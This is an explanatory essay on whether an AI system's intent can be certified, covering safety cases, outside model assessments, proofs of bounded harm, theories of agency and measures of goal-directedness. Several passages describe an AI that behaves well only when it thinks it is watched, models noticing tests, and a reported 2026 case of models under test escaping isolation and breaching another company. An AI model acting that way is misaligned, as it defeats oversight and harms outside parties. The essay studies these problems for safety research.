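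In the same week, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training in which it called safety cases "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks, not deployment.

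Like a certificate, a safety case states its claims and assumptions, but it doesn't have to contain a theorem. In 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". They wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Even this looser standard is in dispute. Feakins and colleagues think the AI field needs to rethink the foundations of its safety cases.

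By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It had also signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine with a team of six over four months:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions.
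- Strong evaluations don't bring out such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

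### What a passed test leaves open

Theorists accept that tests catch faults, but they object that passing a test doesn't show what a system is aiming for, because a record like the cleaning robot's fits several different aims.

Operators could try to tell an approval-seeking robot from a helpful one by designing tests in which the two aims conflict, such as hiding a camera under the rug to see whether the robot sweeps dust there. This would expose a simple approval-seeker, but not one that can work out when its operators will learn what it did. Operators learn what the robot did in any informative test, so this robot would behave as a helpful one would unless it mistook the test for an unobserved situation. That is why the guidelines OpenAI published in September recommend tracking how often models notice that they are being tested, and halting when the rate passes a set threshold.

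One reply from testers is that fitting the same record does not make the rival objectives equally probable. Some objectives would produce good behaviour only if the model constantly worked out who was watching, and it may lack the skills to do that. Anthropic uses its claim about covert capabilities to make this point. The reply gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

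Another reply is that testers can study what training rewarded, as Apollo plans to, or look inside the model, instead of relying on behaviour. *AuditBench* suggests that, as of early 2026, such tools did not reliably work better than conversation with the model. The tools would also have to show what the model represents as true, which may differ from its answers. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge.

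Finally, advocates of testing can point out that human institutions don't certify intent with a theorem either. Employers trust people based on references, track records and supervision, and they limit what a new employee can do alone. The comparison is partly fair, but employers also know a great deal about what people are like. That background knowledge is missing for trained systems, and a theory of agency is one way to supply it.

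OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and inside several layers of isolation. These restrictions limit the effects a model can have, but they don't show whether it is trying to help its operators. Some researchers want to use proofs to limit effects in the same way.

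### Certifying effects

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the environment responds to the system's actions. A safety specification is the property that people want the system to satisfy. A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. Engineers build and examine this world model, which is separate from the one inside an agent that guides its choices.

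A certificate of limited harm needs only the probabilities ρ(o | π), a set H of harmful outcomes and a limit δ. Unlike the expected-utility formula, it doesn't use utilities. The verifier must show that the sum of ρ(o | π) over the outcomes in H is at most δ. If engineers aren't sure which description of the environment is right, they can require the inequality to hold for every plausible one.

Suppose the cleaning robot passes a shelf of glass vases 200 times a day, and its operators' specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance per day that it breaks one. According to the world model, a slow pass has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking something and a fast pass at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, whatever has happened before. The chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the accidents are connected. So if every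 pass is slow, the chance of a breakage that day is at most 200/100,000, or 0.2 per cent, and the robot meets the specification. If every pass is fast, the limit is 20 per cent, which is far too high to certify.

The operators can also work out how many fast passes the limit allows. Eight fast passes and 192 slow ones give 0.8 + 0.192 = 0.992 per cent, which is just inside the limit. A ninth fast pass takes the total to about 1.09 per cent. So they fit a simple device that counts fast passes and holds the robot to low speed after the eighth. The total then stays within the limit whether the robot wants a clean room, approval or nothing at all, so the verifier has to check the device and the arithmetic but not the network that steers the robot. This is a considerable advantage because proving things about a large network's calculations may take an impractical amount of computation.

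A proof that a robot can do only limited harm doesn't show that the robot is helpful, because a robot that never moves would also meet that limit. Operators who rely on such a proof then use ordinary tests to find out whether the robot is useful. That may be enough for many purposes, since a useless robot is an inconvenience and they can replace it.

### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, has proposed a way to supply the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict but would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world.

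One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data and weights each by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it predicts the data. The other part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions according to those weights. The system would treat what people write as something to explain, rather than assume it is true. If the data included a claim that a vase is unbreakable, the system would learn that somebody wrote this, perhaps because the vase is strong or because they were selling it.

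One proposed use of such a predictor is as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Including rival theories in the estimate makes the guard more cautious when its knowledge is limited. Suppose the theory with 90 per cent of the weight puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent, while a rival with the other 10 per cent puts it at 20 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent. A guard with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, even though the leading theory implies that it is safe.

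This doesn't fully remove the question of intent, because someone still has to establish that the predictor has no goals. Training might produce a learned objective too, and a predictor that preferred some outcomes could favour them through its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that each question has one correct answer given the data and the starting weights, so a predictor trained to the optimum couldn't choose answers for their effects. Real training stops short of the optimum, and how much freedom that leaves the predictor is an open question. People could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer, so preventing this requires controlling how the predictor is used.

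### Whether the model and the specification can be trusted

A bound on harm applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate. In the vase example, the true chance of breakage is at most the 0.2 per cent bound from the proof plus the chance that the model is wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the floor is slippery in a way the model ignores, the operators can claim only a bound of 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 per cent. Halving the proof's bound would lower this total by only 0.1 percentage points, so a better proof would help very little. To lower it substantially, the operators would need to find out more about the floor.

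*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Errors can enter through observations, memory, plan evaluation or the execution of actions, and some persist when the model updates itself.

The system's intentions matter again here. A robot that is indifferent to vases will meet the slippery patch about as often as it would by chance. But a system that gains from causing harm, or from doing something that happens to cause it, will look for the situations that the model describes badly. The 5 per cent estimate was for ordinary days, and it does not hold for a capable system that is searching for the exceptions. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when models under test broke out of an isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Any estimate of harm that assumed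 the isolation would hold was wrong from then on. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model need not be complete or exact, provided it errs on the side of caution. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than could really happen. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how slippery a floor is can assume it is as slippery as any floor on the market. But if the assumptions are pessimistic enough, only a robot that is never used will pass. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, pointing to research in which systems learn world models whose error can be measured. Engineers could then add a known error to the bound instead of a guess. However, such a measurement is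 most convincing under the conditions in which it was made, and a robot that changes its behaviour may leave those conditions.

The specification can fail even when the world model is perfect. Nothing in the vase example forbids the robot from shutting the cat in a cupboard so that it can work undisturbed. Listing every such harm would bring back the problem of writing down everything people value. Defenders reply that a list of harms for one narrow job is much shorter than a list of human values, and that the framework ties the specification to a context of use. This is persuasive for a robot that can only drive and vacuum, but much less so for a general assistant that writes text, because whether its advice is harmful depends on what the reader then believes and does. The world model would therefore have to include the reader.

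Britain has run the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme originally aimed to deploy AI in physical systems with numerical safety guarantees, to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. In late 2025 ARIA redirected effort away from its planned work on specialised AI systems. It then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, but let first-round projects continue to their planned end. In May 2026 it published a revised plan focused on open-source tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, mainly for cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced David Dalrymple as director, and he remains as technical adviser.

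ARIA says it made the change because AI progressed faster than it had projected, which falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer way to offer powerful AI is less valuable if anyone can get the unsafe kind. The change is therefore not evidence that the mathematics failed, and ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. Its new funding call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified components and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

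Software suits this method better than almost anything else, because a programming language can have exact rules, and those rules supply most of the world model. Attackers can still exploit whatever the rules leave out, as they have done by reading secrets from a computer's power consumption. The new plan would certify the code that AI agents write but not the agents themselves, and an agent with any aims at all could write a verified program.

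## The case that agency is too loose a notion to build on

A proof that a system is trying to help requires an exact account of what it means for the system to have aims. Some researchers agree that it is often useful to describe a system as trying to do something, but doubt that anyone can make this way of talking precise enough to support a theorem.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the opposing outlook, which expects intelligence to resemble momentum rather than evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought there was none to discover, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings,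 and he expected intelligence to be similar.

His main evidence was that intelligence is messy in people, in animals and in neural networks. He didn't count AIXI as a simple, powerful theory of intelligence, because it relies on brute force, just as he didn't count physics as such a theory of biology. He granted that people cope well with tasks evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that some general principle is at work. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and people don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

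Ngo also described an argument with a friend about contradictory moral preferences. The friend thought tolerating a contradiction was like having a hunch that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. People may wish their tastes were consistent but be unwilling to give up the strongest ones. This matters for a certificate because operators whose wishes conflict may have no single set of wishes for a system's goal to match.

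Defenders of theory answer with a story about two groups of astronomers. One group insists that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule and guesses that they move in circles. The other says nature is too complicated for any such rule. The first group is wrong about the circles but much closer to finding ellipses.

Fitness may also support the sceptics less than it seems to. Biologists can't calculate it from a description of an organism, but they have an exact theory of how differences in fitness change a population. If one strain of bacteria leaves 1 per cent more offspring than another, the ratio between their numbers shifts by 1 per cent each generation. A strain that starts as one in a thousand will make up half the population after about 700 generations. A theory of agency might similarly describe what a system with a given goal will do, without showing how to work out which goal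 a trained network has. That would be a real theory, but it would not be enough to certify that the network is trying to help its operators.

Ngo now accepts something very close to the realism he once criticised, and thinks people should study fields such as sociology and ethics much more the way they study physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he holds that "the principles of agency are scale-free" and that evidence from economics and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment.

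### Agency as a matter of degree

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) falls between these two positions, treating agency as real but a matter of degree. Like Hubinger and colleagues, it separates a system's own goals from what its designers select it to do. Insects, for example, build complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, though no insect understands what those instincts achieve.

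Ngo found the existing accounts of a system's own goals inadequate. Utility functions can describe practically any behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, works only for someone who already has an idea of which goals are likely. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires an explicitly represented objective, but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Ngo proposed six traits instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

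- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are distant in space and time.
- Coherence: it is united behind the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

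A calculator probably has none of the traits on Ngo's list. A satellite navigation program is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. People don't fully meet the list either, because they follow rules regardless of the consequences and are often in conflict with themselves. Ngo offered the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition.

If this is right, the question "does the system have a goal?" has no yes-or-no answer, and anyone proving a theorem would have to say how much of each trait the theorem requires. Ngo also argued that systems don't acquire these traits just by becoming more intelligent, and that training has to select for them. But he expected economic pressure to favour agentic systems because they would be more useful.

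### When "goal" describes the observer's ignorance

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked what people learn from being told that a system has a goal. His *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a prefilled table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the lookup program loses to almost anyone. Only the searching program looks as if it was trying to win, so calling a system goal-directed is a prediction about what it will do in new situations.

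Such a prediction may be accurate because of how the system works, as it is for the searching program, or it may be a default that people fall back on when they don't know how the system works. Before Darwin, people explained living things by the intentions of a designer. Natural selection gave them much more detailed predictions, including how long evolutionary changes should take, and they no longer needed the designer. Similarly, someone who knows that OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself can predict which tricks it has never met, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it was trying to win.

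The difference matters most in extreme cases. People often argue that a very intelligent system will gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. If saying that the system has a goal only means that they have no better model of it, they should be much less sure that it will gather resources. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse the argument in this bare form, but he suspected that some people were relying on it without noticing.

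One reader replied that the table did involve a goal, since somebody had to choose its entries. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this goal need not be inside the program. Similarly, the cleaning robot's good record may reflect its trainers' aims without the robot having any of its own, and a certificate of the robot's intent can't be based on the trainers' aims.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

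More recently, some critics have argued on philosophical grounds that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is divided regardless of anyone's interests. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, while "weed" is a standard counterexample because a weed is just a plant that someone doesn't want. On this view, a person is a bundle of biological processes, impulses and habits, and "agent" is a useful summary of how the bundle makes decisions. This summary works well when people apply it to each other because they are alike, but it could mislead when applied to an AI system.

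These critics object above all to the hidden assumption that agents move towards perfect utility maximisation as they improve. People expect this if they equate agency with perfect utility maximisation, because every actual agent then looks like an imperfect version of it. The critics see no reason why a more capable system couldn't remain a patchwork. They add that the assumption might be self-fulfilling, since AI systems learn from what people write about AI.

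Whether agency counts as a natural kind matters less than the examples. On the view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category that is useful in science has as good a claim to be a natural kind as any other, and agency might qualify. Others reply that evolution and reinforcement learning both favour whatever gets results, so either would naturally produce something like agency. Companies also have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals, however philosophers classify agency. But none of these replies shows that agents must approach the ideal of utility maximisation, a claim people usually support by citing theorems.

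### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known of these theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
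- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative in both cases is Z. This holds for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

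Suppose a robot likes a clean room best and a wrecked room least, and give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. If the robot is indifferent between a dusty room and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a clean room and a 30 per cent chance of a wrecked one, the dusty room has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of clean or dusty is then worth 0.85, so the robot must prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of clean and a 20 per cent chance of wrecked, which is worth 0.8. With ten outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers determine every choice among them. The theorem gives a way to summarise an agent's preferences, but it doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers.

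The usual argument for obeying the axioms is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers Oslo to Rome, Paris to Oslo and Rome to Paris, which violates transitivity. It holds a ticket to Rome and $100, and will pay $1 to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. It pays to swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, then Paris for Rome. It now has its original ticket and $97, and after 33 such rounds it has that ticket and $1.

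In AI safety, such examples became part of a longer argument. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced systems won't follow dominated strategies, so they will maximise expected utility. People then often conclude that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. Critics have disputed both the first premise and this final conclusion.

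### A utility function for every policy

Shah argued that maximising utility does not imply having a goal. Some utility function fits a brick, and his construction gives one that makes any policy optimal. Let h be everything that a system has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy can earn.

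The construction needs one repair when a system can end its own run. Suppose a policy switches the robot off at the third of ten steps, so a robot that follows it earns 3 points. A robot that stayed on would lose the point for that step but could follow the policy for the remaining seven and earn 9 in total. The repaired function gives no points after the first departure from the policy, so staying on earns only 2.

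Shah's example is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. The robot has no preferences, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump. Yet it maximises some utility function, so we can't conclude that a system has a goal just because it maximises a utility function.

The cleaning robot's test record also fits a fourth objective, which is to do exactly what its policy does. The only way to state this objective is to write out the policy, so it doesn't help the operators predict what the robot will do next.

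Utility functions that depend only on the state of the world are harder to fit to a system's behaviour. A robot that carries a vase back and forth until its battery runs down is wasting energy if only the vase's final position matters. But people also care about how an outcome is reached, such as whether someone broke a promise. The theorem gives no reason to expect a system to care only about states.

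Defenders reply that training gives a reason to expect goal-directed systems. Reinforcement learning usually scores a system on later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles do badly and training removes them. This is a good argument, but it depends on how developers train systems and doesn't follow from the axioms. Shah himself thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he objected to presenting this as a consequence of the mathematics.

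Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Many defenders look for this connection in simplicity. If a system can make ten observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences after 100 steps, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real system cannot store a separate response to each sequence, so it must follow a much shorter rule. Defenders therefore propose counting only simple utility functions, which excludes those that merely list a complicated policy.

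The twitching robot shows that this isn't quite enough, because its rule is simple and it still has no goal. A better test is whether describing a system's behaviour by a goal is shorter than describing the behaviour directly. For the noughts-and-crosses program that searches, "win, by these rules" is much shorter than a table of every move. For the twitching robot, mentioning a goal makes the description no shorter. This test rules out the trivial utility functions in clear cases, but its result can depend on the language used for the descriptions.

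*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah. Grace claims that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though not a guarantee of it. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The trivial utility function is a problem for this claim too, because if every system already maximises some utility function, a pressure to maximise one has no effect until someone specifies which utility functions count.

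### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley claims that no theorem shows that agents risk following dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show only that an agent can be led into a certain loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, so they place no constraint on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

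Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same value as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

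Such gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may accept the album in exchange. It has no preference between the album and the egg either, so it may then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

But nothing in its preferences forces it to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022,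 but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so Thornley's objection weakens those as well.

Shah's construction, which gives every policy a utility function, is compatible with Thornley's description of agents without one. Shah's function assigns values to sequences of actions, so it would fit the egg owner's behaviour without assigning fixed values to the egg and the album. An argument about what a system wants from the world depends on fixed values of that kind. Thornley has since used incomplete preferences in a proposal for systems that don't resist shutdown.

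A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, such as Kenneth Arrow's, because nobody has proved that their assumptions always hold. Thornley answers that he took his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors, and that no theorem meets it. The objection has some force against his title but doesn't affect his point about completeness. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* accepts that the claim had been circulating in some form, states it more precisely and sets out to prove it false in general, then looks for variations that might be true.

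### Judging a theory by its results

Kosoy thinks disputes over single axioms miss the point. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats a coherence theorem as evidence for expected utility and doubts that a conclusive proof could exist. A few natural assumptions lead to expected utility, a fairly narrow mathematical object, which is some reason to think it is useful. The better reason is that people have built so much on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Kosoy starts from plausible assumptions and checks whether the resulting theory explains things, connects with other knowledge and works in practice.

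This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific model, and it makes Thornley's result much less damaging. A related defence compares strongly goal-directed systems to atoms and looser ones to molecules, so researchers would study the simple case to understand the messy one. But most of the successes on Kosoy's list concern how to achieve an objective that somebody has already chosen, whereas certifying intent requires finding the objective of a trained system. Kosoy counts this among the key unsolved problems, since a theory should identify which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a utility function.

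Suppose a theory used measurements from inside the maze program trained on red doors to predict, before any test, whether the program would head for blue doors or for other red objects. If the theory did equally well on systems trained in quite different ways, sceptics could no longer say that the goals of those systems were too loose a notion for exact work, or that people ascribed goals to them only out of ignorance. They could still doubt that every capable system has such goals, or that human wishes are definite enough for a goal to match. A theory that only described ideal agents more elegantly would give them no reason to concede anything about trained agents.

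## Whether a system's goal can be defined and measured

To predict where the maze program will go, a theory needs a definition of "goal" that gives the same answer for a given system no matter who applies it. Researchers have proposed several definitions. Each requires certain inputs, and if those inputs include the goal itself, operators can't use the definition to find out what the goal is.

### Hitting a small target

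Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. The system's optimisation power in bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the baseline probability of an outcome ranked at least as high as the one the system reached.

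Suppose ten objects in a room can each be in or out of place, and the operators want as many in place as possible. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, all equally likely at the start. A robot that puts all ten objects away reaches the single best arrangement, which counts as log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of optimisation. If it leaves one object out of place, 11 arrangements are at least as good as the result, so it achieves log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

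The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the operators would put each object back nine times out of ten without the robot, the room already has a 35 per cent chance of being perfect, and a perfect room scores only 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, makes this baseline distribution an explicit input.

An observer also needs a basis for attributing a particular ranking of outcomes to a system. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. His answer resembles the test that rules out trivial utility functions. Mentioning a goal should make the description of what happens shorter, and there must be no better description without the goal. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it always lands heads" describes it well enough without a goal.

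A reader pointed out that an outcome can be unlikely to arise by chance and still be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose any optimiser in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then suggests that there was no optimiser, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one. So anyone who wants to infer an optimiser from an impressive outcome also needs to know what optimisers would usually achieve.

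Yudkowsky's measure does not help determine which goal the cleaning robot has. In every trial, the room was clean, it looked clean and the operator was satisfied, so the robot scores highly whichever of these outcomes the ranking puts first.

### Recovering from interference

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without using a ranking. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.

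One of Flint's examples is a team building a house inside a sealed chamber that contains their food, power, materials and blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The basin is every arrangement of living builders and usable materials, and the much smaller target set consists of the arrangements that include the finished house. A capped bottle of water doesn't meet the definition. The water stays inside, but the target set (water in the bottle) is no smaller than the basin, and if someone moves a molecule outside, it has no tendency to return.

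A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimising system, though only weakly. It recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the whole system recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the system "retargetable", meaning that a microscopic change to the robot's memory could send the ball to the top of the valley instead. No comparably small change would do that without the robot. Flint suggests that retargetability may be close to what people mean by an agent.

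The operators can use Flint's definition to test the robot's goal by experiment. They can hide some dust under the rug, so that the room looks clean but isn't. If the robot removes the dust, rooms with hidden dust are outside the target set, so the robot can't be optimising only for the room's appearance. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, this test doesn't require the operators to guess the goal first.

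However, the target belongs to the whole system, while a certificate of intent has to be about the robot. Flint argues that there is often no answer to which part is doing the optimising, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Suppose the operators complain until the robot fetches the dust. The room, the robot and the operators together recover from the disturbance, but the robot itself may not have removing dust as a goal.

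Critics also object that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer many different environments without first knowing which one it is in, while a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley depends on that particular valley. Without that distinction, a spreading infection also counts as an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page about the problem, says that even simple systems of this kind are optimisers, but describes agents as the more interesting class. It also says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

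### Doing well in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put the variety of environments at the centre of their definition. The universal intelligence Υ of a policy π is the sum, over every computable environment μ, of

2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen computer. AIXI gives its hypotheses the same weights, 2^(−K(μ)), and has the highest possible score.

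The choice of computer can decide which policy counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, a kitchen with a 3-bit program and a garden with a 5-bit program, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A policy that earns 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the garden scores about 0.116, and one with those earnings swapped scores about 0.041. On a computer where the garden has the shorter program, the order reverses. Program lengths differ by at most a fixed amount between two general-purpose computers, but a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless there are restrictions on which computers are allowed.

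*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the argument for favouring simple environments, which Legg and Hutter take from Occam's razor. The measure is also difficult to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit.

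The role of reward is a bigger problem for certifying intent than any of these. Each environment has its own reward, and the formula adds up how much of it the policy collects. A system that collected reward only to gain its operators' trust would score well, and even a highly capable system would score badly if it wanted something other than the reward.

### When it pays to talk about goals

In Dennett's account of the intentional stance, an observer is justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict it. Attributing beliefs and goals works better than studying physical make-up for predicting an animal, but worse for predicting a planet. Yudkowsky's rule about shorter descriptions makes the same idea quantitative.

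In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an "agent" or a "device". They described a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. They demonstrated the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

In a simplified version, the cleaning robot makes ten left-or-right choices and goes to the dirtier side each time. The observer's device hypothesis is that the robot turns at random, which would produce this record with probability 1 in 1,024. The agent hypothesis gives equal weight to eight possible goals and assumes that an agent takes the better action for its goal 90 per cent of the time. One of those goals, "reach dirt", alone contributes 0.9¹⁰/8, or about 0.044, to the probability of the record under the agent hypothesis. That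 is about 45 times the probability under the device hypothesis, so an observer who started with even odds should be about 98 per cent confident that the robot is an agent.

If the observer also considers a reflex that always turns towards dirt, and gives it 1/64 of the weight among devices, the total for devices rises to about 0.017, because the reflex would be certain to produce the record. The odds in favour of an agent then fall to less than 3 to 1, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The answer depends in large part on how plausible the observer found each goal and each mechanism to begin with.

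An intervention might settle whether the robot has a goal or a reflex, which more observations of the same kind won't do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. It derives an algorithm for finding agents from data about how parts of a system respond to such changes. If someone altered the robot's vacuum to blow dust out, a robot with a goal would stop using the vacuum and look for a broom, while a robot with a reflex would keep spreading dust.

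Operators can also use interventions to tell goals apart. If they replace the rug with a transparent one, hiding dust under it no longer makes the room look cleaner. A robot that hid dust for appearance will then change its behaviour, while a robot that always used the bin will keep using it.

The result can depend on what counts as adapting. The noughts-and-crosses program with the prefilled table wouldn't change its moves if the rules changed during a game, but the table would have contained different moves if its builders had worked it out under the new rules. So whether the table adapts depends on whether the builders are part of the system. A later paper on measuring goals raised a technical problem with the algorithm. Someone has to mark which variables describe the mechanisms behind the others, and the algorithm can find an agent in a causal model with these marks but none in an equivalent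 model without them.

### Deriving maximum entropy goal-directedness

That later paper is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the most fully worked out of these definitions. Following Dennett, MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. The derivation for a single decision goes as follows.

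1. Choose the decision D to examine, what the system observes beforehand (S), and a utility function U over some outcome that the decision can affect.

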